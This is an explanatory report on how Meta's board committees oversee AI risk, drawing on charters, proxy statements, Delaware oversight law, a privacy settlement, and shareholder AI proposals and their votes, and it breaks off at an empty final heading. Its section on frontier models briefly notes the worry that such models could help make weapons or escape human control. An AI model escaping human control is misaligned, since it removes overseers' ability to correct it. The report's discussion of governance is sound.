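# Meta's board oversight of AI risk and the Audit and Risk Oversight Committee

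## What Meta's board committees do and who controls the vote

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, develops its own AI models, and builds AI features into apps that about 3.6 billion people use every day. Managers run this work, and a board of twelve directors, whom shareholders elect each year, is responsible for overseeing them. The board delegates much of that oversight to committees. In April 2024, Meta told its shareholders that AI fell under the Privacy Committee, though writers on Meta's governance commonly name the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, which the board disbanded in June 2025. How much these assignments matter depends on what board committees do and who controls the election of directors.

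### Proxy statements and charters

Outsiders learn most of what they know about these arrangements from the proxy statement, which a US listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting to describe the board and the matters up for a vote. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2024) announced a meeting on May 29, 2024, at which shareholders would elect ten directors, confirm the choice of auditor and vote on ten shareholder proposals.

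The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, requires some of what companies write about risk in these documents. In 2009 it added Item 407(h) to Regulation S-K, its disclosure rulebook, to give shareholders better information about risk and governance. Under this item, a company holding an election of directors must describe "the extent of the board's role in the risk oversight" of the business. It must also describe how the board is led, including whether one person is both chief executive and chairman, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, holds both positions.

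Item 407(h) requires a company to describe its board's role in risk oversight, but it lets the board keep that work or give it to a committee. The rule does not mention AI. According to *Comment Letter Trend* (2023), a note on the rule by the law firm Orrick, the SEC sent at least 36 letters in 2022 asking companies with thin descriptions for more detail about the board's role. The risk table in a proxy statement is still the company's own summary. It is good evidence of how the board has divided its work, but not of how well anyone does that work.

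A board committee is a small group of directors assigned to handle particular subjects. Its charter sets out its responsibilities, usually in more detail than the few lines in the proxy statement. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee* (2022) deals mostly with accounts. The committee, made up of at least three independent directors, hired the outside auditor, reviewed the quarterly and annual financial statements and oversaw the internal audit department. One section of the charter covered risk and required the committee to review four kinds of exposure with management at least once a year: financial and enterprise risk; legal and regulatory compliance; environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters; and cybersecurity. The committee could review other risks as it saw fit, except for privacy and data use, which belonged to the Privacy Committee. The charter does not mention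 AI. The committee could investigate any matter, with full access to the company's records and staff, and hire its own experts at Meta's expense.

However, Meta wrote in the committee's charter that it was "not intended to establish by its own force any legally binding obligations", and described the listed duties as a guide. If the committee skipped its yearly cybersecurity review, a shareholder could not sue on the charter alone. The shareholder would have to show that the directors had broken a duty imposed by law, though the charter might serve as evidence.

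### What directors do when they oversee

According to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), senior management identifies and assesses the main risks, plans how to reduce them, and reports to the board and its committees. The internal audit department also reports to them, sometimes with outside advisers, and each committee tells the full board what it has done. Directors read the reports, question them and ask for something different if they are not satisfied. *Risk Management and the Board of Directors*, a law firm's memorandum of August 2021, gives the usual legal view that a board "cannot and should not be involved in day-to-day risk management". It advises directors to monitor the key risks actively and to keep minutes that show they did.

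Meta's directors do this work part-time. The full board met eight times in 2025, and the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee met six times that year before it ceased to exist. The committee's 2022 charter let members rely on what managers told them unless they actually knew it was wrong. That rule is reasonable for people with other jobs, but it leaves directors dependent on the managers they are checking. If engineers find a serious fault in an AI model, a director will probably hear of it only if someone in management thinks it belongs on the agenda.

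Some shareholders made a similar complaint about Meta's handling of harm on its platforms. In *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee*, a shareholder proposal (a shareholder's request put to a vote, usually advisory, at the annual meeting), they asked for an independent review of the committee. They wanted the review to establish, among other things, how often management brought "red flag" issues to the board and how deeply the board considered them.

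### Cambridge Analytica and the two committees

The proposal also describes the committee's origins. In 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the personal data of about 87 million Facebook users without their permission. According to the proponents, the board widened its audit committee's charter that year and renamed the committee the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. The new charter required a review "at least annually" of risks that included data privacy, community safety and cybersecurity. The proponents were critics of the committee, but their account is consistent with the 2022 charter, which sets the same schedule for cybersecurity and ESG risks.

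Responsibility for data privacy soon moved out of that committee. Since 2012, Facebook's privacy practices had been subject to a consent order, a settlement with continuing obligations, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In March 2018 the FTC announced that it was investigating whether the company had complied. Facebook's board approved a settlement in June 2019, under which the company paid $5 billion and accepted a new twenty-year order that took effect in 2020.

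The new order required a privacy committee of independent directors. The FTC wanted to end Zuckerberg's unchecked control over decisions about users' privacy, and an ordinary committee was badly suited to that. Members of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, for example, served at the discretion of the board, which Zuckerberg chaired. The Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee, another group of independent directors, had to vet candidates for the Privacy Committee. Meta's *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (the Privacy Committee's later name) required the nominating committee to be satisfied that each member had no compromising relationships and could understand compliance programs and data protection policies. The order also brought in an outside assessor, who examines Meta's privacy program every two years. The directors oversee the assessor's selection and reports.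 The Audit & Privacy Committee has had these duties since June 2025.

From 2020, Meta had one board committee for risk in general and another for privacy, which a US government order required. Either committee could plausibly have overseen AI systems that learn from personal data.

### The duty of oversight

Meta is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law governs its directors' duties to the company. The state's Court of Chancery set out the duty of oversight in a 1996 case about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors for referrals. The court reasoned that directors must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has a system for bringing legal problems to their attention.

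Later decisions made this into a test that a plaintiff can meet by showing either that the directors put no reporting system in place at all, or that they had one but "consciously failed to monitor or oversee" it and so missed problems needing their attention. Either way, the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Directors who tried and did badly are not liable, so these claims rarely succeed.

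Claims that directors failed in their oversight duties became somewhat less hopeless after Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The company had food-safety staff and government inspections, but its board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for managers to report on the subject, even though food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors go forward. The ruling gives boards a legal reason to assign their most important compliance risks to a named committee and record the discussion.

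Delaware courts have applied the duty of oversight mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks that turned out badly. Directors are therefore most exposed to liability over AI where a statute or a regulator's order already binds the company.

Facebook's privacy failures were a case of that kind, because the 2012 order was in force. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) reports that the resulting lawsuit was the first with Caremark claims to reach trial. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025) includes a history of the case written by lawyers for both sides. The first shareholder sued in April 2018. Others went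 to court for Facebook's internal records before suing the directors, and after a separate trial over the records, the company eventually had to hand over 33,888 pages.

The plaintiffs alleged that directors and officers had failed to make Facebook obey the 2012 order, and that the board had overpaid the FTC in 2019 to spare Zuckerberg personal liability. The defendants denied all the allegations. In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss the claims for breach of duty. The trial opened on July 16, 2025, and lasted a day. The next morning, after four failed mediations, the parties accepted a mediator's proposal, and the court approved the settlement in April 2026.

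The settlement was for $190 million, which Insurance Journal (2025) reported the directors' insurance would pay. It also reported that the plaintiffs had sought at least $7 billion, while DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025) put the demand at $8 billion. On either figure, the company recovered less than 3% of the claim. The plaintiffs' lawyers could ask for up to 30% of the settlement, or $57 million, plus up to $4.8 million in expenses.

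Meta also agreed to change some of its rules. PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures* described these reforms as confidential, but they are public, in Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025):

- A designated board committee will receive a summary every quarter of the privacy issues that whistleblowers raise through the company's hotline.
- Directors will have their own code of conduct.
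- Zuckerberg will no longer decide whether a director has a conflict of interest. The lead independent director will normally do so, with the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee settling disagreements.
- The chief legal officer or a delegate must approve executives' plans for selling shares before any sale takes place.

The first of these bears most directly on oversight because it gives directors a source of information other than management's reports. But it covers privacy, and none of the terms mentions AI. Some press accounts counted the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers among the gains, although it was already company policy.

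PPC Land went too far in also seeing the settlement as a precedent for holding directors financially accountable, because the individual directors admitted nothing, insurers were to pay, and no judge decided whether anyone had breached the duty of oversight. The case shows that a claim of this kind can survive for seven years and bring a board to trial. The next claim might not arise under the same law, because Meta officials have said they are considering moving the company's incorporation out of Delaware.

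### The share classes and the 61%

Voting against directors, the usual remedy for shareholders who dislike how a board handles risk, has little effect at Meta because Zuckerberg holds nearly all of the company's Class B shares. Each Class B share has ten votes, while each Class A share, the kind the public trades, has one.

| Date | Class A shares | Class B shares | Class B votes | All votes | Class B's share of votes |
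|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2.200 billion | 0.349 billion | 3.490 billion | 5.690 billion | 61.3% |
| April 2026 | 2.196 billion | 0.342 billion | 3.424 billion | 5.620 billion | 60.9% |

On April 1, 2026, Zuckerberg's own shares, about 13.5% of the total, carried 60.8% of the votes. This makes Meta a controlled company, one in which a single person or group holds most of the votes. Nasdaq, where Meta is listed, does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, a compensation committee or an independent nomination process. Meta has chosen to have all three. Eleven of its twelve nominees in 2026 count as independent, and the board may nominate only people whom the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee has recommended. But Zuckerberg's votes alone are enough to elect every member of that committee to the board.

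Nasdaq's definition of independence is also narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. Hock Tan, who sat on the Audit & Privacy Committee until May 2026, is chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom. Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025. Meta's board considered the payments and concluded that they did not interfere with Tan's judgment as a director.

Zuckerberg's voting power also limits how much support a shareholder proposal can get if he opposes it. If every share voted, such a proposal could win at most 39.2%, even with the support of every other shareholder. A proposal that won only 20% would therefore have received just over half of the votes outside his control.

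## Where Meta's proxies and charters put AI oversight, 2024 to 2026

### The April 2024 proxy statement

In April 2024 the board had three standing committees, and Meta showed shareholders in a table which risks each of them oversaw. AI came at the end of the Privacy Committee's list, among "other privacy and product-related matters", together with youth and well-being. The Audit & Risk Oversight Committee had a longer list:

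- financial and enterprise risk, meaning threats to the business as a whole
- legal and regulatory compliance
- environmental, social and governance policies
- cybersecurity
- "special topics", which included content governance, community safety and security, human rights and civil rights
- the internal audit department and the company's procedures for managing risk

The full board kept strategic and business risk for itself, along with planning for Zuckerberg's eventual successor as chief executive.

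A reader could easily miss the entry on AI. Just before the table, Meta described each committee's principal responsibilities, but its description of the Privacy Committee doesn't mention AI. It covers the privacy program that the FTC order requires, the outside assessor, internal privacy audits, and compliance with privacy laws and the EU's Digital Markets Act. On the previous page, Meta said the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee oversees "our major risk exposures". Anyone who read only these descriptions and considered AI a major risk would probably have assumed that the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee oversaw it, rather than the Privacy Committee.

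Elsewhere, the proxy statement attributed AI oversight to the board as a whole. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote in his letter to shareholders that the board was committed to overseeing "key and evolving risks in areas such as AI, child safety, and human rights". In its response to a shareholder proposal on AI-generated misinformation, the board wrote that it oversaw AI risks "both directly and through its committees", without naming any. In another response, about the AI systems that target advertising, it named the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, but as the overseer of human rights risks.

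These passages are compatible with the table, since a board that delegates a subject remains responsible for it. But an outsider can learn more from the table, because only the table names a committee for AI as such.

The two committees were also less separate in practice than on paper, because they shared members. Nancy Killefer, a retired McKinsey partner, chaired the Privacy Committee, whose other members were Kimmitt and Peggy Alford, a former PayPal executive. Killefer and Alford also sat on the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, with Tracey Travis (its chair), John Arnold and Hock Tan. If managers took an AI problem to the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee instead of the Privacy Committee, two of the three directors responsible for AI would still have heard about it. In 2023 the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee met ten times and the Privacy Committee six times.

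All three members of the Privacy Committee met the independence tests of both Nasdaq and the FTC order, though two had connections to Zuckerberg or Meta. Alford had spent about 18 months as chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Zuckerberg's philanthropic organization, before becoming a director in 2019. Kimmitt is senior international counsel at WilmerHale, a law firm that earned about 5% of its 2023 revenue from Meta. As a director, he did none of the firm's work for Meta, and he receives no pay from it. The board concluded that neither connection interfered with the director's judgment.

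### The charters of May 30, 2024

New charters took effect the day after Meta's 2024 annual meeting. The *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) renamed the Privacy Committee and made it principally responsible for helping the board with product compliance, meaning whether Meta's products meet laws and company rules. Product compliance included content governance and integrity, youth and well-being, and "Artificial Intelligence development and implementation".

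This is the broadest assignment of AI oversight in any of the charters. "Development" suggests building models, and "implementation" suggests using them in products. At Meta, those uses include ranking posts, choosing advertisements and running chatbots. The committee also gained content governance, which the April table had listed under the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee.

The committee's duties on AI were much less specific than its duties on privacy. The charter contains twelve numbered duties, most of them about privacy. Every year the committee had to receive the written privacy program and a review of the main privacy risks. Every quarter it had to hear from management about newly discovered risks and meet the outside assessor without management present. For product compliance, the committee had to "provide oversight" and oversee the related internal audits. The charter sets no schedule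 for reports on AI and provides for no outside examiner of AI.

The FTC order probably explains the difference, because it required much of the privacy work and no regulator had imposed anything similar for AI. The membership rules also reflected the order and did not require knowledge of AI.

Meta's *Audit & Risk Oversight Committee Charter* (2024), which took effect on May 30, 2024, does not mention AI. Its provisions on internal audit, legal compliance and other risks each leave product compliance to the Privacy Committee. Under the 2022 charter, the committee could have taken up AI through its general power to review other risks, but the 2024 charter limited that power to problems other than product compliance.

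### How far the common description holds

The April 2024 table and the May 2024 charter both assigned AI oversight to the Privacy Committee. The common claim that it was assigned to the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee is therefore wrong.

In its April 2024 proxy statement, Meta gave the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee "primary oversight" of its responsible business program and listed responsible AI among the key areas of that work. This is some evidence that AI fell under the committee, but a subject could evidently be part of the program while another committee supervised it. The key areas also included data privacy, and according to the same proxy statement, the Privacy Committee led the board's oversight of that.

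The description is more accurate for particular risks to which AI contributes. The theft of an unreleased model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) would have been a cybersecurity failure, and the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee reviewed cybersecurity every year. Heavy losses on data centers built for AI would have been a financial risk. Until the end of May 2024, a surge in AI-generated hate speech on Facebook could have reached the committee as a content governance issue. The Privacy Committee oversaw AI, while the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee oversaw several of the risks that AI could make worse.

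Meta's website may contribute to the mistake. Both of the May 2024 charters were still there in mid-2026, about a year after the board disbanded the committees. In June 2026 the site still listed Tan and Travis as members of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, although both had left the board in May. A researcher who found that page through a search engine could reasonably think the committee was still active.

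### The June 2025 restructuring

On June 1, 2025, the board replaced the two committees with the Audit & Privacy Committee, which took over the accounts, the privacy program and product compliance. The board also added the Risk & Strategy Committee, with a short charter about business plans and their risks. The Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee continued.

Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) mentions AI once, in the twelfth of seventeen duties. The committee is to oversee product compliance "in respect of cybersecurity, generative AI, youth health and well being", as well as integrity and general compliance with the law. Since then, it has been roughly right to say that Meta's audit committee oversees AI, at least generative AI, provided this refers to the new Audit & Privacy Committee.

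"Generative AI", meaning systems that produce text, images and other media, is narrower than the "development and implementation" of AI in the 2024 charter. It does not obviously include the systems that rank posts or target advertising, but the general reference to product compliance probably covers them because they are parts of Meta's products. Meta has also described the committee's role more broadly than the charter does. In the April 2026 proxy statement, the board wrote that it oversees the company's "AI data practices", including the use of personal information to train models, primarily through the Audit & Privacy Committee.

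Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025) gives the committee the job of reviewing strategic initiatives, including those in technology, product development and new lines of business, and advising the board on balancing growth against the company's exposure to risk. The charter does not mention AI, but Meta invests so heavily in AI that a review of its technology strategy would very likely cover it. The charter gives the committee no express power to approve or stop a project.

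Meta's *Management*, a page on the company's investor website, listed the members of both committees in July 2026.

| | Audit & Privacy Committee | Risk & Strategy Committee |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the charter | Generative AI, under product compliance | Not named; the charter covers technology |
| Chair | Nancy Killefer | Charles Songhurst |
| Other members | Peggy Alford, John Arnold | Marc Andreessen, John Arnold, Dana White |
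| Fewest members allowed | Three | Two |
| Independence required by the charter | Nasdaq's rules and the FTC order | None |
| How members join | The board appoints people whom the nominating committee recommends | The board appoints anyone it chooses |
| Meetings in 2025, from June | Five | Two |

The two committees share only one director, Arnold, who made his career in energy trading. Killefer and Alford oversaw privacy and AI under the old arrangement and continued to do so under the new one. Kimmitt, the third member of the Privacy Committee, now sits on no standing committee, though he is still the lead independent director. Songhurst is a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft, Andreessen is a venture capitalist, and White runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship.

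All four members of the Risk & Strategy Committee, which weighs growth against risk, are independent under Nasdaq's rules, but the committee's charter does not require this. The charter would allow the board to appoint a Meta executive, including Zuckerberg. The board can also remove a member at any time, whereas removing someone from the Audit & Privacy Committee requires a recommendation from the Compensation, Nominating & Governance Committee.

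The merged Audit & Privacy Committee took on most of the duties of its two predecessors but met less often. From January through May 2025, the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee met six times and the Privacy Committee three times. The merged committee met five times in the remaining seven months. These counts don't measure how long the meetings were or what the directors discussed, and a merged committee may avoid hearing the same report twice. Still, the committee must now fit AI in alongside the quarterly accounts, the outside auditor, tax, cybersecurity and the FTC order, several of which have legal deadlines.

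Neither of the new charters repeats the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee's duty to review financial and enterprise risks each year. The Risk & Strategy Committee could carry out such a review, since it exists to help the board oversee "risk and strategy", but it has no schedule for one and no minimum number of meetings.

### A chatbot that harms a minor

If one of Meta's chatbots encourages a fourteen-year-old to self-harm, the date of the incident determines which directors were supposed to be overseeing that risk.

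Meta's April 2024 proxy statement was inconsistent about which committee oversaw the risks of a chatbot talking to a teenager. Its risk table assigned AI and youth well-being to the Privacy Committee, but community safety to the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee. Responding to two shareholder proposals, one on child safety and one on a minimum age for social media, the board wrote that it oversaw these subjects "through its audit & risk oversight committee". A parent with a complaint would have written to Killefer, the Privacy Committee's chair, after reading the table, or to Travis after reading the board's responses. The committees' overlapping membership made the complaint less likely to get lost, but each committee could reasonably have assumed that the other was dealing with it.

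By June 2024, the charter of the renamed Privacy Committee covered AI, young people and content governance, while the charter of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee excluded product compliance. The audit committee might still have heard about the case if the parents had sued, because it reviewed legal matters that could significantly affect Meta's financial statements.

From June 2025, the Audit & Privacy Committee was responsible for the case. Its charter lists generative AI and youth health and well-being in the same sentence, and the committee also monitors lawsuits large enough to affect the accounts. On paper, this is the simplest of the three arrangements because one committee is responsible for the product, the child's welfare and the financial consequences.

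Responsibility is harder to assign if the chatbot broke no rule. Product compliance covers whether a product meets the law and the company's own standards, and Meta's standards might have allowed the conversation. Because the charter lists youth well-being under product compliance, the Audit & Privacy Committee would be entitled to ask whether the standards were too weak. But a decision to make chatbots more emotionally engaging for teenagers would also involve product development, which the Risk & Strategy Committee reviews. The charters direct the two committees to coordinate but don't specify which would have final authority.

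### Severe risks from frontier models

The documents are least clear about the gravest risks, those of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Researchers worry that such models could help people make biological weapons or carry out major cyberattacks, or could escape human control. Meta's stated aims include "personal superintelligence", so it matters in practice which directors oversee these risks.

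In his letter in Meta's April 2026 proxy statement, Kimmitt credited the full board with overseeing the development of frontier models, investments in "key talent and technologies", the use of AI in the core business, and the expansion of computing capacity. The passage, about AI strategy and infrastructure, does not mention risk or safety. Two years earlier, Kimmitt had named AI first among the evolving risks that the board was watching. In the 2026 letter, he described AI as a matter of strategy and used the language of risk for youth safety and content.

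The letter to shareholders is good evidence only that the full board considers frontier models part of its responsibilities. Such letters are a poor guide to what directors discuss, and a board that follows a model's development may well ask how dangerous the model is.

The charters cover some severe risks better than others. The Audit & Privacy Committee oversees Meta's legal compliance in general, which includes compliance with laws that regulate frontier models, such as California's SB 53. The committee would also be responsible if a Meta chatbot told a user how to make a weapon, since that would be a failure of a generative AI product.

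Whether to train or release a much more powerful model may not be a question of compliance. Meta's tests could show that a new model is capable of serious harm even though no law or company rule forbids its release. Under the 2024 charter, the Privacy Committee could have cited its responsibility for AI "development", although the charter treated that as a compliance matter. The 2025 charter no longer mentions "development" in connection with AI. The Risk & Strategy Committee could advise the board on whether the benefits justified the danger, but its charter does not require management to bring it the test results.

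That leaves the full board, which has said that it oversees the development of these models. Both 2025 charters allow it to act in place of a committee on almost any matter. Zuckerberg chairs the board and, as chief executive, leads the company's effort to build the models.

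## Shareholder proposals on AI and the board's replies

Shareholders have tried to find out how well Meta's directors oversee the harms its products can do. In 2022 and 2023, some proposed an outside review of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee, and between 2024 and 2026 others made six proposals about AI. The board opposed the proposals, and none passed. The votes still give a rough measure of how many investors other than Zuckerberg wanted to know more.

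### How a proposal reaches the ballot

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a listed company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal and supporting argument, up to 500 words in total, in its proxy statement. To qualify, a shareholder must have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two or $25,000 for one, according to *Proxy Paper* (2025), a guide to Meta's 2025 meeting by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis. At Meta's share price in May 2026, four shares were enough to meet the $2,000 threshold. The board prints its response below the proposal. A proposal passes if it receives more votes for than against, but the board could still decline to produce any of the AI reports that shareholders have requested.

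The rule lets companies leave out proposals on certain grounds, for example that they concern ordinary business. Companies used to ask the SEC's staff beforehand whether it would object. In November 2025 the staff announced that it would stop assessing most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company still had to give notice, but if it stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, the staff would reply, without judging the merits, that it did not object.

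That made exclusion easier, but Meta's ballot still had ten shareholder proposals in 2026, compared with nine in 2025 and ten in 2024. These counts don't show how many proposals Meta left out.

A company can also exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in the past five years and the latest proposal won less than 15% of the vote. Meta (2024) invoked this rule against a proposal on lobbying, and could now invoke it against one of the AI proposals.

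### Proposals to review the committee itself

The first attempt to change how Meta's board oversees risk came in 2018, when shareholders proposed a risk oversight committee, but the proposal failed. In 2022, another group of shareholders asked for an independent assessment of the Audit & Risk Oversight Committee's "capacities and performance" in overseeing risks to public safety and the public interest. Their proposal appears on the page *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee at FACEBOOK, INC* in the database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network.

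They alleged that Facebook had shown advertisements for alcohol and weight-loss drugs to children as young as 13, let violent militia groups grow, and failed to remove misinformation about coronavirus and the 2020 election. They also cited Meta's own research, in which 32% of girls who felt bad about their bodies felt worse after using Instagram. They suggested more access to experts, training for directors, and a way for employees to report problems to the committee anonymously. The proposal received 10.46% of votes.

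Harrington Investments, the AFL-CIO (the US trade union federation) and a shareholder named Mary Hawkins filed a revised version in 2023, asking for an independent law firm to do the review (Harrington Investments, 2023). The new text, *Performance Review of Audit and Risk Oversight Committee*, added white supremacist advertisements and misconduct on Meta's virtual reality platforms to the list of failures, and cited directors' duty of oversight under Delaware law. Meta opposed this version as well, and it failed. Neither version mentioned AI.

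The alleged failures are evidence that Meta's products did harm, but they reveal little about the committee's oversight. Its members might never have heard about the militia groups, or they might have heard, asked good questions and received assurances that turned out to be wrong. Outsiders could not tell which had happened, and that was the best reason for a review.

Meta later agreed to something close to one of the suggested remedies, a quarterly summary of whistleblowers' privacy complaints, in the 2025 settlement of a shareholder lawsuit.

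### Misinformation and advertising, 2024

Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, led the 2024 proposal on misinformation made with generative AI. Its co-filers were Hawkins and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at technology and media companies. They asked the board for a yearly report on the risks to Meta and to the public, what Meta planned to do about them, and how it would measure the results.

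The proponents' most specific argument was that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, probably doesn't protect text and images that Meta's own models produce. Meta could therefore be liable for a chatbot's falsehoods, although it had not been liable for its users'. The proponents also noted that Meta had split up its responsible AI team in November 2023, just before a year of major elections.

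The board replied that Meta's content rules already applied to posts regardless of how they were made, that more than 90 fact-checking partners reviewed viral claims, and that images from Meta's own generator carried visible and invisible markers. The board did not address the argument about Section 230.

Mercy Investment Services, which invests for the Catholic order Sisters of Mercy, led the other AI proposal that year with the Canadian fund manager NEI Investments. They wanted an independent human rights assessment of the AI systems that decide which advertisements each person sees. The investors argued that advertising brought in more than 98% of Facebook's revenue and that these systems could discriminate. They also argued that a worldwide assessment should not be hard, because EU law already required Meta to give regulators some data on such practices.

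The board answered that Meta had recently assessed human rights risks across the company, and that this work covered targeted advertising under the heading of privacy. It also cited limits on how advertisers could target housing, job and credit ads, and a new system meant to make the audience for those ads more representative. These are relevant safeguards, but the proponents wanted an outsider to examine one system closely. Meta's own human rights team had led the assessment, which was designed to rank risks.

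### Training data, deepfakes and chatbots, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative nonprofit, asked Meta for an annual report on the risks of using outside data unethically or improperly to build its AI, the precautions Meta takes, and how it measures whether they work. NLPC pointed to Meta's record, including a €1.2 billion fine for breaking EU data protection law. At the annual meeting, NLPC (2025) argued that Meta should use privacy to set itself apart from competitors such as Microsoft and Alphabet. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records that Anima, a mainstream asset manager, planned to vote for the proposal.

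In 2025, shareholders separately proposed that Meta report on the role of deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI) in the sexual exploitation of children online. The board opposed both proposals.

NLPC made the same request again in 2026. The board replied that Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's chats with its AIs, but not on private messages with friends and family unless someone in the conversation shares them with the AI. Each new product goes through a risk review. The board added that the Audit & Privacy Committee oversees product compliance "including in regard to the development of AI" and regularly meets with managers about AI.

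Mercy Investment Services also returned, with the Norwegian firm Storebrand and the US firm Dana Investment Advisors. They urged the board to oversee and publish a data protection assessment of Meta's use of people's chatbot conversations to choose their advertisements and other content. Meta had announced this practice in October 2025, to start that December. The proponents argued that people tell chatbots about their health, beliefs and relationships, and that Meta offered no way to opt out completely.

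The board replied that Meta had notified users and would not target advertisements using conversations about sensitive topics such as religion, health or politics. It said people could also adjust which advertisements they saw through their preferences. This answers part of the complaint about intimate information but not the complaint about opting out, because choosing which advertisements to see is different from stopping Meta from collecting the conversation.

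In another 2026 proposal related to AI, shareholders asked how Meta would keep its climate commitments as its data centers used more energy. The board opposed this too, noting that the Audit & Privacy Committee oversees environmental strategy.

### Estimating the independent vote

Meta reports its vote counts to the SEC on Form 8-K without separating the two classes of shares. Analysts estimate the independent vote by assuming that Zuckerberg voted against a proposal and subtracting his votes from the total.

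Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists about 504 million votes for the 2026 proposal on AI data use and 4,447 million against. The Class B shares present at the meeting carried 3,423 million votes. If all of those were cast against the proposal, the other shares cast 1,024 million votes against it, and 33% of their votes (504 out of 1,528 million) were in favor.

The same method, applied to the counts in that filing and in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), gives these results:

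| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Share of all votes | Independent vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes, 2025 | 321 million | 4,656 million | 6.5% | 20.7% |
| AI data use, 2025 | 494 million | 4,481 million | 9.9% | 31.9% |
| AI data use, 2026 | 504 million | 4,447 million | 10.2% | 33.0% |
| Chatbot data, 2026 | 328 million | 4,629 million | 6.6% | 21.4% |

The assumption about Zuckerberg is safe because his votes far outnumber all the votes in favor of any of these proposals, so he can't have voted more than a fraction of his shares for them. The method leaves out abstentions and shares whose brokers had no instructions. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* (2026), a newsletter article, removed only Zuckerberg's own votes instead of all Class B votes and got 32.9% and 21.3% for 2026, almost the same figures.

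The 2024 misinformation proposal did much better. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) put its independent support at 56.3%, excluding the shares of the founder and "a small group of corporate insiders". If outside shareholders cast about 1.5 billion votes, as they did in 2025 and 2026, roughly 845 million were for the proposal and 655 million against. Adding the 3.49 billion Class B votes of early 2024 to the opposition lowers support to about 17% of the total, so the proposal would have lost by almost five to one even with majority support from outside shareholders.

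Estimates from a proposal's backers deserve some caution. In 2026, proponents of giving every Meta share one vote wrote that 88% of outside shareholders had supported the idea in 2025, but the method above gives 82.5%. Open MIC may have made choices that similarly raised its 2024 figure, although an error of that size would still leave support at about half.

Support for the AI proposals was lower in 2025 and 2026 than in 2024, but they were different proposals from different groups. The only one that shareholders voted on twice, NLPC's, gained about one percentage point. Other votes suggest that much of the fall had little to do with AI. A proposal for a report on child safety won 59.1% of the independent vote in 2024, by its backers' count, and about 43% in 2025. Independent support for one vote per share stayed above 80% throughout. Outside investors seem less interested in reports on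 social harm than they were, but just as unhappy with Zuckerberg's control.

That control also affects which proposals can be resubmitted. NLPC's proposal has failed twice, most recently with 10.2% of the vote, so Meta can exclude a similar one for the next three years. Because Class B shares account for about 69% of the votes cast, reaching the 15% threshold requires almost half of the independent vote. At a company without a controlling shareholder, a proposal backed by a third of outside investors would easily qualify for resubmission.

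### Proxy advisers and large investors

Many funds hold shares in thousands of companies and pay proxy advisers to recommend how to vote. The two largest advisers are Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS). Glass Lewis introduced a policy on AI in its 2025 guidelines. It expects companies that develop or use AI to have effective board oversight of it, and may recommend voting against the directors responsible if poor oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. The ISS guidelines for US companies that year had no separate policy on AI oversight.

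Glass Lewis supported both AI proposals at Meta's 2025 meeting. It reasoned that more disclosure about training data would help shareholders understand how Meta managed AI risks, and that a report on deepfakes could help them judge the company's exposure to regulatory action and loss of trust. Glass Lewis also recommended withholding votes from six of the fifteen director nominees, but AI was not among the reasons it listed. It supported Nancy Killefer, who chaired the committee then responsible for AI, and she won 99% of the vote.

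Most outside shareholders did not follow Glass Lewis on the AI proposals. By Glass Lewis's figures, Vanguard, BlackRock, Fidelity's parent FMR, Capital Research and State Street together held about 27% of Meta's shares in May 2025. That equals about 44% of the independent votes cast that month. Such firms have their own voting policies and staff. Proxy advisers' influence may shrink, because Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027 and tailor its advice to each client's views.

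### What the AI proposals would have changed

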